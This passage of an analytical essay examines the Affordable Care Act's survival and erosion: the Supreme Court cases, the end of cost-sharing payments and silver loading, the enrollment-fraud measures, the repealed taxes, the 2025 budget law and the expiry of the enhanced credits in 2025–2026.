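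The way Democrats passed the ACA also left it with weaknesses that lawyers could exploit. Scheffler describes the four words at issue in *King* as reportedly a drafting error. A conference committee of the two chambers would usually have reviewed the text and might have caught the error, but after Scott Brown's election the House had to accept the Senate's bill as it stood. Even without a conference, Congress could probably have corrected the wording in the companion bill, which changed the tax credits, if anyone had noticed the error.

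Congress often repairs mistakes like this with a short technical bill. But by the time the lawsuits over the credits began, Republicans controlled the House, and they did not want to repair a law they were trying to repeal. One Republican aide, whom Highsmith quotes, feared that if the challengers won, Obama would say "all Congress has to do is fix a typo".

Two other lawsuits were pending when the Court decided *King* (Denniston, 2015, *Saving the subsidies, saving the health care law*). In one, the plaintiffs argued that Congress had not passed the ACA by the procedure the Constitution requires, because Harry Reid had put the Senate's text into an unrelated House bill. The plaintiffs lost. House Republican leaders brought the other lawsuit, partly over the government's cost-sharing payments to insurers, and in 2016 a trial judge ruled for them on the payments.

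### Whether people's reliance on the law swayed the judges

The same nine justices heard the 2012 and 2015 cases, and the law did better in the second. When they heard the first, the exchanges and the Medicaid expansion were still almost two years away. Striking down the law would have cancelled future benefits, but few people would have lost insurance they already had. By 2015, a ruling against the tax credits could have cut off millions of people within weeks.

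Both parties acted as though the justices would care about the disruption. The Obama administration said publicly it had no plan for a defeat. Senior Republicans published articles promising to protect anyone who lost the credit, although their party was divided over whether to do so. Scalia seems to have believed the Republicans. When the government's lawyer described the consequences of losing, Scalia answered that "this Congress would act".

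Highsmith thinks that the start of benefits also weakened the challenge from outside the Court. In 2012 nearly the whole Republican Party supported the lawsuit. In 2015 the challengers struggled to recruit elected Republicans, who worried they would be blamed if their constituents lost coverage. On this view, a legal attack is most dangerous for only a short time after a law passes.

The later history doesn't fit this theory very well. Far more people relied on the ACA in 2018 than in 2012, yet 18 states and a Republican administration asked the courts to strike down all of it. Reliance may still make some politicians nervous about winning such a case.

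The 2015 opinion in *King* is also weaker evidence than it appears. Roberts discussed the death spiral to work out what Congress had meant in 2010, and he could have made the same argument before anyone had enrolled. Judges also have more reason to consider consequences when they interpret an unclear statute, as in *King*, than when they decide whether a law is constitutional, as in 2012.

Anthony Kennedy was the only justice who opposed the law in the first case and supported it in the second. Reliance on the law could explain the change, but at the hearing in *King* he raised a different concern, that the challengers' reading would let Congress coerce states into running exchanges by threatening to withhold their residents' tax credits. He and six other justices had made a similar objection to the Medicaid expansion.

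### Whether an earlier start would have saved the Medicaid expansion

Legal scholars Abbe Gluck and Thomas Scott-Railton, whom Scheffler quotes, believe the Court would have found it very difficult to make the Medicaid expansion optional if the program had been running before the 2012 ruling. Millions of people would already have been using it, and states would have built their budgets around the federal money.

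The opinions give little support to this view. Roberts objected to the threat to states' existing Medicaid funds, which would have been the same if the expansion had already begun. He also wrote, in an extract in KFF Health News' *Roberts Says Law’s Offer To States On Medicaid*, that the Court was not considering whether the law was sound policy. Two liberal justices who had voted to uphold the mandate agreed with him about Medicaid. They presumably did not want to damage the ACA, so a larger number of beneficiaries seems unlikely to have changed their reading of the Constitution.

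Scheffler suggests that Congress could have prevented the case by paying the whole cost of the expansion forever, because states would then probably have had no standing to sue. This seems doubtful, since a state that refused the expansion would still have risked losing its existing funds.

An earlier start would probably have helped more after the ruling than before it. If the expansion had already been running in every state, governors could have left it only by ending people's coverage, and fewer would have been willing to.

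The mandate case could easily have come later too. A federal statute, the Anti-Injunction Act, generally stops people from challenging a tax before they have paid it, and one appeals court had dismissed a suit against the mandate for that reason. SCOTUSblog's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012) reports that the justices held that the statute did not apply, which let them decide the case before the mandate took effect. Otherwise the challengers would have had to wait until people began paying the penalty in 2015, when the exchanges had millions of customers.

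### What defenders could do, and how close the votes were

The groups that gain from a law can go to court themselves, even though they cannot vote a justice out of office. Insurers recovered their money in 2020 by suing for it. In the Texas case, states that wanted to keep the ACA took over its defence when the federal government stopped defending the law, and they brought the case to the Supreme Court. Elections also mattered, because the House joined the defence only after Democrats won back the chamber in 2018.

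The table shows how many justices would have had to change sides to reverse each result.

| Question before the Court | Vote | Justices who would have had to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the mandate was constitutional (2012) | 5–4 for the law | 1 |
| Whether states could lose existing Medicaid funds (2012) | 7–2 against the law | 3 |
| Whether the federal exchange could offer tax credits (2015) | 6–3 for the law | 2 |
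| Whether the government owed insurers money (2020) | 8–1 for the insurers | 4 |
| Whether the challengers could sue over a mandate without a penalty (2021) | 7–2 for the law | 3 |
| Whether the preventive care panel was lawful (2025) | 6–3 for the law | 2 |

The law was safer in 2021 than the margin suggests. Three more votes would only have allowed the case to continue, and the challengers would still have had to show that the whole Act depended on an unenforceable mandate. Two of the three justices Trump had appointed voted to dismiss the case, as did Thomas, who had opposed the law in 2012 and 2015.

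The 2012 mandate ruling is the only one that a single justice could have reversed. Scheffler identifies Roberts's reported change of mind and John McCain's 2017 vote as the two moments when the ACA might have died. Roberts's vote mattered much more. McCain's stopped only the "skinny" bill, while a fifth vote against the law in 2012 would have ended the Medicaid expansion and the tax credits before they began, leaving the patients, hospitals and governors who later fought repeal with nothing to defend.

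## Administrative sabotage and the subsidy formula

Congress and the courts left most of the ACA standing, but the president's appointees run much of it. They decide how to advertise the federal exchange, how long people have to sign up and what proof of income to demand. In 2017 an administration that wanted to repeal the law took over those decisions.

Critics called what followed "sabotage", meaning that officials were using their powers over the law to weaken it because Congress had failed to repeal it. Health Care for America Now's *Failing to Repeal the Affordable Care Act (ACA) in Congress, Trump Continues* (2017), a statement from a campaign group, accused Trump of "systematically working to dismantle the law". The charge is about both motive and damage, which don't always go together. Officials gave reasons for each measure, some of them good. The measure that drew the most criticism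 in 2017 made insurance cheaper for many of the law's customers.

### The end of the cost-sharing payments

The cost-sharing payments began in 2014 and reimbursed insurers for the discounts that poorer exchange customers get on deductibles and other charges. The law firm Baker Donelson cites an estimate of about $7 billion for 2017. Trump continued the payments month by month while threatening to end them in order to pressure Democrats to negotiate, according to KFF Health News' *Following Through On Months Of Threats, Trump Vows To 'Immediately' End Insurer*. On October 12, 2017, the acting health secretary, Eric Hargan, ordered an immediate stop to the payments.

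The administration's official reason was that Congress had never provided the money. Hargan's order, *Payments to Issuers for Cost-Sharing Reductions (CSRs)* (Hargan, 2017), came with a legal opinion from Attorney General Jeff Sessions. Sessions pointed out that the ACA added the premium tax credit, but not the cost-sharing payments, to a permanent appropriation for tax refunds, which lets the Treasury pay what it owes without an annual vote in Congress. The Obama administration had at first asked Congress for the money, but later decided that the refund appropriation covered both subsidies because they were two parts of one programme. House Republicans had already persuaded a trial judge that this was wrong.

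Eighteen states and the District of Columbia sued to restore the payments. They argued that Trump was breaching his constitutional duty by trying to "undermine, rather than faithfully execute, the ACA". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Health and Human Services Halts Cost-Sharing Reduction (CSR) Payments* (2017), the judge refused to order the payments to continue while he considered the case. He called the dispute over the appropriation "close and complicated" but thought the administration seemed to have the better argument at that stage.

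The legal reason was serious but probably not the only one. In its announcement, reprinted in PNHP's *Trump's abrupt termination of cost-sharing reductions* (2017), the health department called Obamacare "bad policy" before it mentioned the appropriation. The next morning Trump tweeted that the law was "imploding" and that Democrats should call him to fix it, as the health journal AJMC (2017) reported.

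### How the subsidy formula absorbed the loss

Insurers still had to give poorer customers the discounts, so they raised premiums to cover the cost. Exchanges rank plans by the share of a customer's medical costs they cover, with bronze below silver and gold above it. Because the discounts come only with silver plans, most insurers added the cost to silver premiums, a practice called silver loading.

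Silver premiums also determine the size of the premium tax credit:

credit = price of the benchmark plan − a set share of the customer's income

The benchmark is the second-cheapest silver plan in the customer's area. Customers can spend the credit on a silver plan or on most other plans on the exchange.

Suppose someone earns $30,000 a year and the formula sets their share at 8% of income, or $200 a month. The table shows what happens if silver loading raises the benchmark premium from $400 to $480 a month while a bronze plan's premium rises by $20.

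| Monthly amount | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark silver plan, full price | $400 | $480 |
| Tax credit | $200 | $280 |
| Silver plan, after the credit | $200 | $200 |
| Bronze plan, full price | $300 | $320 |
| Bronze plan, after the credit | $100 | $40 |

This customer pays the same for silver as before and $60 less for bronze. A customer who earns too much for a credit pays $80 more for silver or $20 more for bronze.

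The government loses money. In the example, it pays an extra $80 a month for every customer who gets a credit, including bronze customers, who never received the cost-sharing discounts, and silver customers whose incomes are too high for the discounts. The extra credits can therefore cost much more than the payments they replace.

CBO had predicted this two months before Trump stopped the payments. *The Effects of Terminating Payments for Cost-Sharing Reductions* (2017) forecast that silver premiums would rise by about 20% in 2018, and that many customers with incomes up to twice the poverty level would use their larger credits to buy the same silver plans at a similar net price. AJMC reports that CBO also expected the federal deficit to grow by $194 billion from 2017 to 2026, and the number of uninsured people to fall slightly starting in 2020 as the larger credits attracted customers.

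The forecast for the first year was less reassuring. CBO expected about 5% of people to live in areas with no insurer in the individual market in 2018, according to Fox Business' *CBO*. CBO also assumed insurers would learn of the decision before they had to finalise their prices, and warned that more would leave the exchanges if they learned too late. Hargan's order came less than three weeks before 2018 enrolment opened, but Trump had been making the threat for months, giving insurers and state regulators time to prepare higher silver prices.

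The exchanges did not collapse. Policy Options reports that 11.8 million people signed up for 2018, down from 12.2 million for 2017. In 2016, Oberlander had recorded a warning that without the payments, insurers would have to leave the exchanges or raise premiums dramatically. Premiums did rise, but under the subsidy formula the Treasury paid most of the increase.

The formula also changed who would gain if the payments resumed. Insurers would no longer need to add the unreimbursed costs to silver premiums, so the credit would shrink and the customer in the example would pay $100 for bronze again. Customers without a credit would gain from cheaper silver plans. Insurers still add these costs to their premiums, and in May 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the federal exchange, told them to show how they do it (CMS, 2026).

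### Where the protection ends

The formula could offset the loss because the permanent appropriation for the credits has no upper limit. When premiums rose, the Treasury paid larger credits without asking Congress. Even Sessions accepted in his legal opinion that the ACA had funded the credits permanently. The cost-sharing payments also followed a formula, but they had no appropriation of their own, so Congress could leave them unfunded by doing nothing.

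People without a credit had no such protection. In 2018 this group included everyone with an income above four times the poverty level. Policy Options says these were the people the changes really squeezed, and that it was too early to tell whether they would blame the ACA or the Trump administration. If they blamed the ACA, the higher premiums would be a form of self-undermining feedback caused by the law's opponents.

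The formula sets what the government owes an eligible customer, but it also depends on agency officials to decide who counts as eligible and how hard to look for new customers. Most of the other disputed measures used these powers.

### Advertising, sign-up periods and short-term plans

In August 2017 the administration cut the advertising budget for the federal exchange from about $100 million a year to $10 million. It also cut grants to "navigators", local organisations that help people enrol, from about $63 million to $37 million, and to $10 million the following year. Officials said advertising was producing diminishing returns and that many navigators had missed their enrolment targets.

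The administration also shortened the annual sign-up period from about three months to six weeks. It argued that a longer period let people wait until they discovered a health problem before buying insurance. That concern is reasonable, because the rules for insurers encourage such delay. But people who are already ill have the strongest reason to meet a deadline, and healthy people are more likely to need a reminder. A short period with little advertising could therefore leave insurers with sicker customers, the problem the administration said it wanted to prevent.

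On the day the cost-sharing payments ended, Trump also announced an executive order telling agencies to loosen the rules on several kinds of insurance, including short-term plans, to increase "choice and competition" (quoted by PNHP). Short-term plans are meant to cover gaps between other insurance. Insurers can refuse sick applicants for these plans and leave out benefits that the ACA requires elsewhere. The Obama administration had limited the plans to less than three months, but a 2018 rule allowed them to last almost a year, or up to three years with renewals.

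A short-term plan could be much cheaper than an exchange plan for a healthy person without a credit. But when healthy people leave the exchanges, premiums there rise. The formula again protects customers who receive the credit. People who earn too much for a credit and are too ill for a short-term plan lose the most.

Exchange sign-ups fell slowly during these years:

| Year of coverage | Sign-ups |
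|---|---|
| 2016 | 12.7 million |
| 2017 | 12.2 million |
| 2018 | 11.8 million |
| 2019 | 11.4 million |
| 2020 | 11.4 million |

Exchange enrollment fell by about 10% in four years, but it is hard to say how much of the decline the administration caused. Part of it came before the cuts to advertising. The mandate's penalty ended in 2019, Virginia and Maine moved some exchange customers into Medicaid that year, and low unemployment meant more people had insurance through work.

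States that ran their own exchanges controlled their own advertising and could keep longer sign-up periods. Sign-ups stayed roughly level in those states but fell on the federal exchange. This suggests that outreach mattered, but the comparison is only partial, because states that chose to run an exchange were also friendlier to the law in other ways.

### The case for stricter enrolment rules

Trump's second administration justified its measures mainly as a response to fraud. The enhanced credits had made benchmark plans free for people with incomes between 100% and 150% of the poverty level. Insurers pay brokers a commission for each person they enrol, and someone who owes no premium gets no bill, so a dishonest broker could earn commissions by signing people up without their knowledge.

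There is good evidence that some brokers did this. From January to August 2024, CMS received 183,553 complaints from people enrolled without their consent and another 90,863 about unauthorised plan switches. *Fraud in Marketplace Enrollment and Eligibility* (Pestaina, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) adds that the Biden administration suspended 850 brokers that year and restricted brokers' ability to change the accounts of people they had not enrolled.

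In June 2025, CMS issued its main rule on the subject, which required more proof of income and ended year-round enrolment for people with incomes up to 150% of the poverty level. It also charged people $5 a month if an exchange had automatically re-enrolled them in a free plan, until they confirmed their eligibility. CMS (2025) said the rule would lower premiums by about 5% and save taxpayers up to $12 billion in 2026. CMS also projected that 725,000 to 1.8 million people would lose coverage, according to TechTarget's *CMS finalizes changes to ACA Exchange eligibility process*. A federal court in Maryland then suspended important parts of the rule.

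Pestaina and colleagues object that the rule and the July 2025 budget law place most of the new burden on customers, even though the fraud allegations mostly concern brokers. In June 2025, CMS removed more than 1,000 brokers from its list of suspensions and terminations. By September 2026 it had become stricter with brokers. Scripps News' *Trump admin cancels Obamacare coverage for 760,000, citing improper signups* reports that CMS had sent termination notices to more than 200 brokers since January and warned another 569 that they might lose access.

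Pestaina and colleagues also distinguish improper enrolment from fraud, which requires an intention to deceive. Customers qualify for the credit based on the income they expect in the coming year, which is hard to predict for people with irregular work. Among people who start a year below the poverty level, 61% finish it with an income more than 20% different from what they earned in the first three months. Congress expected such errors and had the tax authorities correct them afterwards.

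### How much enrolment was improper

The health department's main estimate, from *ACA Exchange Enrollment in 2026* by Nelson, Malani and colleagues, is that improper enrolment peaked at 5.6 million people in 2025. This figure includes people who misstated their income and "phantom" customers who did not know they had a plan.

To estimate the 5.6 million, the researchers took the growth in enrolment since 2019, subtracted the people they thought had moved to the exchanges from Medicaid, from other insurance or from being uninsured, and classed the rest as improper. If they underestimated how many uninsured people signed up because a plan was free, their figure is too high.

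They support the estimate with data on insurance use. In 2024, 40% of customers in the plans that were free to people with the lowest incomes made no claims. In plans with even a modest premium, the share was mostly below 25%. People who don't know they are insured won't make claims, so the difference fits the fraud explanation. But free insurance also attracts healthy people who would not have paid for it, and they make few claims.

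Another finding is harder to explain without some phantom customers. Among people in free plans who began to owe a premium after an exchange automatically re-enrolled them, about 18% used to lose coverage for not paying, but around half did from 2024 to 2026. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that some who lost coverage may have been real customers who did not think the plan was worth the price.

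The analysis is weakest on 2026. Nelson and colleagues estimate that enrolment has dropped by 2.9 million since 2025, and they attribute the whole drop to the administration removing or blocking improper customers. This would mean that almost nobody left because of higher prices, even though the enhanced credits had just expired. Sources inside CMS doubted that the fraud checks were the main cause, according to Fierce Healthcare's *1 in 5 marketplace enrollees dropped their coverage in 2026* (2026).

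The department estimated that 2.6 million improper enrolments remained in 2026, about 13% of the total. Yet CMS claimed in July that as many as 35% might be illegitimate (Cirrone and Mizell, 2026, *Trump admin puts Obamacare Marketplace agents on notice for possible violations*). With 19.2 million people enrolled, 35% would be about 6.7 million, more than the department estimated for the worst year.

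### The removal of 760,000 people

On September 22, 2026, Vice President JD Vance announced that the government was cancelling about 315,000 enrolments covering 760,000 people. He said that these people did not exist or had been enrolled fraudulently by brokers, and that the cancellations would save $2.2 billion. He also said that some enrolments lacked Social Security numbers or immigration documents, according to WVIA's *Trump administration to remove 760,000 Affordable Care Act enrollees over fraud claims* (2026).

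CMS had sent insurers lists of suspicious accounts and relied on them to contact the customers. A lack of response did not prove that an account was fake, since real customers may also ignore a letter or miss a phone call. Appleby (2026), in *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans, Trump Administration Has Added Some*, reports that CMS has since reinstated a small number of people it had wrongly removed. More mistakes may be found as people try to use their insurance, and healthy people could take months to notice that they have lost it.

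Supporters of the removals, such as Brian Blase of the Paragon Health Institute, a conservative think tank, say they were long overdue. The total is well within the health department's estimate of improper enrolment, but that does not show that CMS removed the right people. Cynthia Cox of KFF agreed that fraudulent enrolments should end, but questioned whether all the removed enrolments were fraudulent and objected that CMS had acted outside the normal regulatory process. Ellen Montz, who ran the exchanges under Biden, praised some of the administration's work against fraud but said it had not explained how it chose whom to remove.

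CMS is reviewing another 419,000 enrolments, and insurers have until after the November midterm elections to report which customers failed to respond. CMS also tried to impose a six-month ban on new broker registrations, but a federal judge struck it down, according to TechTarget's *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*.

Measures like these may be harder for the law's defenders to fight than the repeal bills of 2017. Few people will defend fraudulent enrolments, and customers who lose coverage by mistake find out one at a time. Premiums, immigration rules and fraud checks are also changing at the same time. In an Associated Press article published by the Los Angeles Times as *Affordable Care Act changes*, Cox said she expected fewer people to enrol for 2027, "but it's going to be harder to understand why".

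## What was repealed, cut or allowed to expire

Officials can run the ACA badly, but only Congress can repeal parts of it. Congress has never repealed the whole law, yet by the end of 2019 it had abolished several of the law's taxes and its main controls on costs, and few voters noticed. In 2025 Congress went further and cut coverage, by passing a budget law in July and letting the enhanced credits expire in December.

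### The provisions Congress removed

The table lists the main losses from the original law. Scheffler, in *The Ghosts of the Affordable Care Act*, gives the history of each.

| Provision | Who gained | Who paid | How visible the benefit was | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care insurance (the CLASS programme) | People who would later need care at home or in a nursing home | The same people, through premiums | Low, because it never opened | The Obama administration gave it up in 2011, and Congress repealed it in January 2013 |
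| Individual mandate penalty | Insurers and their customers, because healthy buyers kept premiums down | People without insurance | Low, though the penalty itself was very visible | Congress set it to zero in December 2017 |
| Medicare cost board (IPAB) | Taxpayers | Doctors, hospitals and drug companies, through lower payments | Very low, because it never had any members | Congress repealed it in 2018 |
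| Tax on costly employer plans (the "Cadillac tax") | Taxpayers, and workers whose employers raised wages instead | Employers, insurers and workers with generous plans | Very low, because it never took effect | Congress delayed it twice and repealed it in December 2019 |
| Fee on health insurers | Taxpayers | Insurers, and probably their customers | Very low | Congress suspended it and repealed it in December 2019 |
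| Tax on medical devices | Taxpayers | Device makers and importers | Very low | Congress suspended it and repealed it in December 2019 |

Apart from the long-term care programme, every provision in the table imposed a cost on particular people or companies in return for a benefit that few people would notice. The Cadillac tax is the clearest example. Workers pay no tax on the insurance their employers buy, and many economists think this leads employers to offer overly generous plans instead of higher wages. The ACA would have put a 40% tax on the part of a plan's cost above a threshold, initially about $10,200 a year for one person. The tax on a $12,200 plan would have been 40% of $2,000, or $800. The threshold would have risen with general inflation, but health costs usually grow faster, so the tax would have applied to more plans each year.

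Employers, insurers and unions formed the Alliance to Fight the 40 to oppose the tax. Economists were almost the only prominent supporters of the tax, and 101 of them signed a letter defending it in 2015.

The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB) had much the same problem. If Medicare spending grew faster than a target, its 15 experts would have had to propose savings, which would take effect unless Congress found equivalent ones. To make the board acceptable, Congress barred it from rationing care, raising premiums or reducing benefits. Its main remaining tool was cutting payments to doctors, hospitals and other suppliers, so nearly the whole health industry opposed it. Conservatives also called it a "death panel", despite the ban on rationing. Spending never grew fast enough to require the board's proposals.

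Some liberal Democrats also supported repealing the device tax, including Amy Klobuchar, Al Franken and Elizabeth Warren, whose states have large device industries. Scheffler cites an estimate that repealing the device tax, the insurer fee and the Cadillac tax will together cost the government about $375 billion over ten years.

Congress has therefore removed much of the ACA's funding while keeping most of its spending. Scheffler points out that many Democrats voted for these repeals, so partisan conflict cannot fully explain them. He includes the mandate penalty among the bipartisan repeals, which seems to be a mistake because no Democrat voted for the 2017 tax law that ended it.

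The long-term care programme failed because of its design. It would have paid people at least $50 a day towards their care after five years of enrolment. Joining was voluntary and open to people who already expected to need care, so the programme faced severe adverse selection. The law also barred it from using general tax revenue. Kathleen Sebelius, Obama's health secretary, told Congress in October 2011 that she saw no "viable path forward".

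Congress ended other provisions by withholding money. The National Health Workforce Commission was meant to advise on shortages of doctors and nurses. It had support from both parties, so the drafters saw no need to guarantee its funding. Congress never provided any, and the commission has never met.

The non-profit insurers called co-ops opened, but Congress cut their federal support from $6 billion to $2.4 billion and replaced the planned grants with loans. They had more than a million customers in 2015, but only three of the original 23 co-ops were left by September 2023. Their customers did not become a strong constituency, perhaps because they could move to another subsidised plan on the same exchange.

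### How the compromises of 2010 weakened the law

Scheffler thinks many of the ACA's losses began with "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", choices that helped Democrats pass the bill but made the law less secure. Democrats had to limit the bill's cost, stop the health industry from defeating it and reassure people who already had insurance.

The $900 billion limit on spending encouraged Democrats to delay the main benefits until 2014. Opponents therefore had almost four years to attack the law before most of its beneficiaries gained anything. Obama had also promised that the law would not add to the deficit, so Democrats needed taxes to help fund it, and these gave insurers, device makers and unions reasons to lobby against parts of it.

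The deals with hospitals and drug companies kept two powerful industries from fighting the bill. But they also limited how much the law could do about high prices, which later became a common complaint. Relying on private insurance reassured people who liked their plans but made the government's role harder to see.

This argument assumes that a sturdier bill would have failed. That is plausible for the late start and the use of private insurance, since the bill had no votes to spare in the Senate. It is less plausible for the workforce commission, because guaranteeing such a small budget would probably not have lost any votes. The exchange website's failure in 2013 also did not result from a concession made to win votes.

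Eileen Burgin, who interviewed congressional staff, concluded that policymakers were "broadly oblivious" to the law's future. She thought nobody could know whether more foresight would have prevented some of its troubles. Some of its weaknesses were probably tradeoffs and others mistakes.

Oberlander and Weaver explain in *Unraveling from Within?* how such weaknesses can turn into self-undermining feedback. People who suffer obvious losses may organise against a law. If its costs grow quickly, officials worried about the budget may look for cuts. A public failure by the agency in charge can also damage the law's reputation, as the failure of the ACA's website did. The political damage tends to be worse when the losses come soon after passage, the beneficiaries are unorganised and politicians can win votes by publicising the losses. The ACA met all three conditions in 2013, when insurers cancelled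 millions of policies.

Politicians often try to avoid this by starting a law's benefits early and its costs late, but a late start can backfire. The Cadillac tax was not due to begin until 2018, which gave its opponents eight years to organise. Congress could abolish it without taking money from any existing programme, because none yet depended on its revenue.

Oberlander and Weaver add that self-undermining feedback is rarely enough to change a law. People who have lost out must usually wait for sympathetic politicians to take power, and opponents of change have many chances to block it. The Cadillac tax was unusually vulnerable because it was opposed by both unions, which are close to the Democrats, and employers, which are often closer to the Republicans.

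### Why the exchanges survived without the mandate

The exchanges did not collapse after the mandate penalty ended, though many economists had warned of a death spiral without a mandate. Ending the penalty did raise premiums, and one study that Scheffler cites found that it also increased the share of people without insurance by about half a percentage point.

Scheffler offers two explanations. Economists may have overestimated the mandate's effect from the start, or the mandate may have been necessary only until people got used to having insurance. A third possibility is that many people didn't know Congress had eliminated the penalty. In early 2018, fewer than a third of Americans knew. That could have delayed the effect of the repeal, but it can hardly explain why the exchanges were still running years later.

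The subsidy formula probably protected the exchanges more than any of these. The credit rises with premiums, so most customers have little new reason to leave when prices go up. Customers without a credit do, but they were a minority. If this explanation is right, cutting the credits should harm the exchanges more than ending the mandate did. That prediction was tested in 2026, after Congress let the enhanced credits expire.

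### The budget law of July 2025

Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency again in 2025 and used reconciliation to pass a large budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. No Democrat voted for it, and Trump signed it on July 4. It reduced taxes and cut Medicaid. *By the Numbers*, from the left-leaning think tank CBPP, puts the Medicaid cut at more than $900 billion over ten years, the largest in the programme's history.

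Republicans kept the Medicaid expansion, but most adults covered by it will have to show that they work, study or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month, unless they qualify for an exemption. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that this requirement will save $325.6 billion, by far the largest saving among the health provisions listed by the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025). The office also estimates that limits on the taxes states charge hospitals will save another $191.1 billion.

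The budget office expects the law to leave 10 million more people uninsured in 2034. KFF's *How Will the 2025 Reconciliation Law Affect the Uninsured Rate* breaks this down into 7.5 million from the Medicaid changes, 2.1 million from changes to the exchanges and 0.4 million from other provisions. The work requirement alone accounts for 5.3 million, according to CBPP.

Many immigrants who are in the country legally, including refugees without a green card, will lose their tax credits for exchange plans in 2027. KFF's *What to Expect During 2027 Open Enrollment* explains that people who lose Medicaid because of the work requirement will also be ineligible for the credits. They therefore cannot fall back on the exchanges, which were supposed to cover people Medicaid does not. Customers who underestimate their income will also have to repay more of their credit.

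The law kept the 90% federal share of the expansion's cost, which the Senate's main bill in 2017 would have phased out. A lower share would have activated trigger laws in several states and forced other governors to find the money or end coverage themselves. With the share unchanged, Republican senators from expansion states could vote for a large cut and still say the expansion had survived. The law also kept the original premium tax credits and the ban on refusing sick customers.

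Most of the coverage losses will come after the 2026 elections. Georgetown CCF's *New CBO Health Coverage Estimates of Budget Reconciliation Law* (2025) reports the budget office's estimates of 1.3 million more uninsured people in 2026 and 5.2 million in 2027. Democrats delayed the ACA's benefits in 2010 and faced two congressional elections before most people had received any, whereas Republicans in 2025 delayed much of the harm until after the 2026 elections.

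### How the enhanced credits expired

Congress created the enhanced credits in a 2021 pandemic relief law, at first for two years, and extended them in 2022, again temporarily. They lowered the cost of exchange plans for customers who already had a credit and made credits available for the first time to people earning more than four times the poverty level.

This second group had the most to lose. Suppose a 60-year-old earns $65,000 a year, just above the old income limit, and the benchmark plan costs $1,000 a month. The enhanced credits limited what this person paid for that plan to 8.5% of income, or about $460 a month. When the credits expired, they had to pay the full $1,000.

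Democrats tried to force an extension of the credits in autumn 2025 by refusing to support a government funding bill without one. Much of the government shut down on October 1. Republicans said they would not negotiate until it reopened, according to Luhby (2025), in *Obamacare enrollees get first look at 2026 prices as premiums soar*. Democrats wanted a decision before enrolment opened on November 1, because customers who saw the new prices might leave and not come back even if Congress later restored the credits.

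The shutdown ended in November without an extension, though Senate Republicans had agreed to hold a vote on the credits. In December a majority of senators, including a few Republicans, voted for a Democratic bill to extend them for three years, but it fell short of the 60 votes it needed. A Republican alternative also failed. The credits expired on December 31.

In January 2026 the House passed a three-year extension. House Republican leaders opposed the bill, but a majority of members had signed a petition to force a vote, and some Republicans joined the Democrats to pass it. The Senate did not approve it.

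Opponents of an extension had some good arguments. Congress had created the larger credits for an emergency that was over, and free plans had made it easier for dishonest brokers to enrol people without their knowledge. An extension would also have cost $350 billion over ten years, according to Luhby.

### Why a sunset favours opponents

The enhanced credits had many of the same defenders that had helped save the ACA in 2017. More than 20 million people had exchange plans, most Americans wanted an extension, and insurers lobbied for one. But the credits would lapse on a set date unless Congress renewed them, so this time the defenders, rather than the opponents, had to get a bill passed.

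| | Repealing a permanent benefit | Renewing an expiring benefit |
|---|---|---|
| If Congress does nothing | The benefit continues | The benefit ends |
| In the House | Opponents need a majority | Defenders need a majority |
| In the Senate | Opponents need 60 votes, or a simple majority under reconciliation | Defenders need 60 votes, or a simple majority under reconciliation |
| At the White House | Opponents need the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers | Defenders need the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers |
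| In the budget office's estimates | Repeal saves money | Renewal costs money |

In July 2017, 51 senators were enough to stop the "skinny" repeal bill. In December 2025, a majority of senators voted to extend the credits, but the extension needed 60 votes and failed. Reconciliation would have removed that requirement, but normally only the party that controls Congress can use it, and that party did not want an extension.

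A sunset also affects how the budget office counts the cost of a policy. Its forecasts already assumed that the credits would end, as Georgetown CCF's *Medicaid, CHIP and Affordable Care Act Marketplace Cuts* (2025) notes. On paper, letting them lapse therefore cost nothing, and keeping them added $350 billion in spending. The effect on coverage was also easy to overlook, because the usual figure of 10 million more uninsured people covers only the July law. The credits' expiry adds 4.2 million, or 5.1 million in the CBO (2025) figure that includes part of the effect of a new rule on exchange enrolment. This is why some estimates of the total are about 14 million and others about 15 million.

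A sunset also makes it harder to blame anyone. Members of Congress who wanted the credits to end could let them expire without voting to raise premiums.

Democrats accepted the sunset for some of the same reasons they had delayed benefits in 2010. A temporary benefit costs less on paper, so it is easier to pass. Scheffler also cites the 2021 relief law's larger tax credit for families with children, which Congress let expire that December. Supporters may hope that people will grow so attached to a temporary benefit that no future Congress will dare to end it, but its renewal depends on who holds power when it expires. Democrats controlled Congress in 2022, when they renewed the enhanced credits, but not in 2025, when the credits expired.

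The credits would probably have survived if they had been permanent. To end them, Republicans would have had to pass a separate bill or add another unpopular cut to the July law, which needed the vice president's tie-breaking vote in the Senate. Some of the Republicans who later voted for an extension might have refused. The credits might still have been repealed, since Republicans did pass Medicaid cuts in the July law that will leave more people uninsured than the credits' expiry will.

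### The exchanges after the expiry

The exchanges shrank in 2026 but did not collapse. The table combines figures from KFF's *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* (2026) and *The Average Marketplace Deductible Grew by About $1,000 Per Person in 2026*, and from *2026 ACA Open Enrollment What Happened* (2026), an analysis by the actuarial consultancy Wakely.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
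|---|---|---|
| People enrolled in February | 21.8 million | 19.2 million |
| Share of people who signed up and were still covered in February | 90% | 83% |
| Average monthly payment after the credit | $113 | $178 |
| Share of sign-ups for bronze plans | 30% | 40% |

Sign-ups fell by only about 5%, but many people then failed to pay or cancelled their plans, so enrolment fell by 12%. More people chose bronze plans, which cover less of their medical costs. Enrolment probably fell further during the year. SAN's *Obamacare insurers seek double-digit rate hikes despite plummeting enrollment* reports a forecast by Wakely that average enrolment for 2026 would be 17% to 26% lower than in 2025. Even so, more people had exchange plans in February than before the enhanced credits began.

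The differences between states make it hard to believe the health department's claim that its removal of improper enrolments explains the whole decline. New Mexico, the only state to replace the lost credits in full with its own money, was also the only state where enrolment rose, by 14%. Enrolment fell by an average of 6% in states that run their own exchanges and 15% in states that use the federal one.

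Stricter checks on brokers could explain some of the gap between federal and state exchanges, but they don't easily explain why Minnesota, which runs its own exchange, lost 27% of its customers. KFF suggests that Minnesota lost so many because its exchange customers have relatively high incomes, as a separate programme covers many poorer residents. More of the exchange's customers would therefore have lost their credits entirely. In a KFF survey of people who had exchange plans in 2025, eight in ten of those who changed or dropped their coverage gave cost as a reason.

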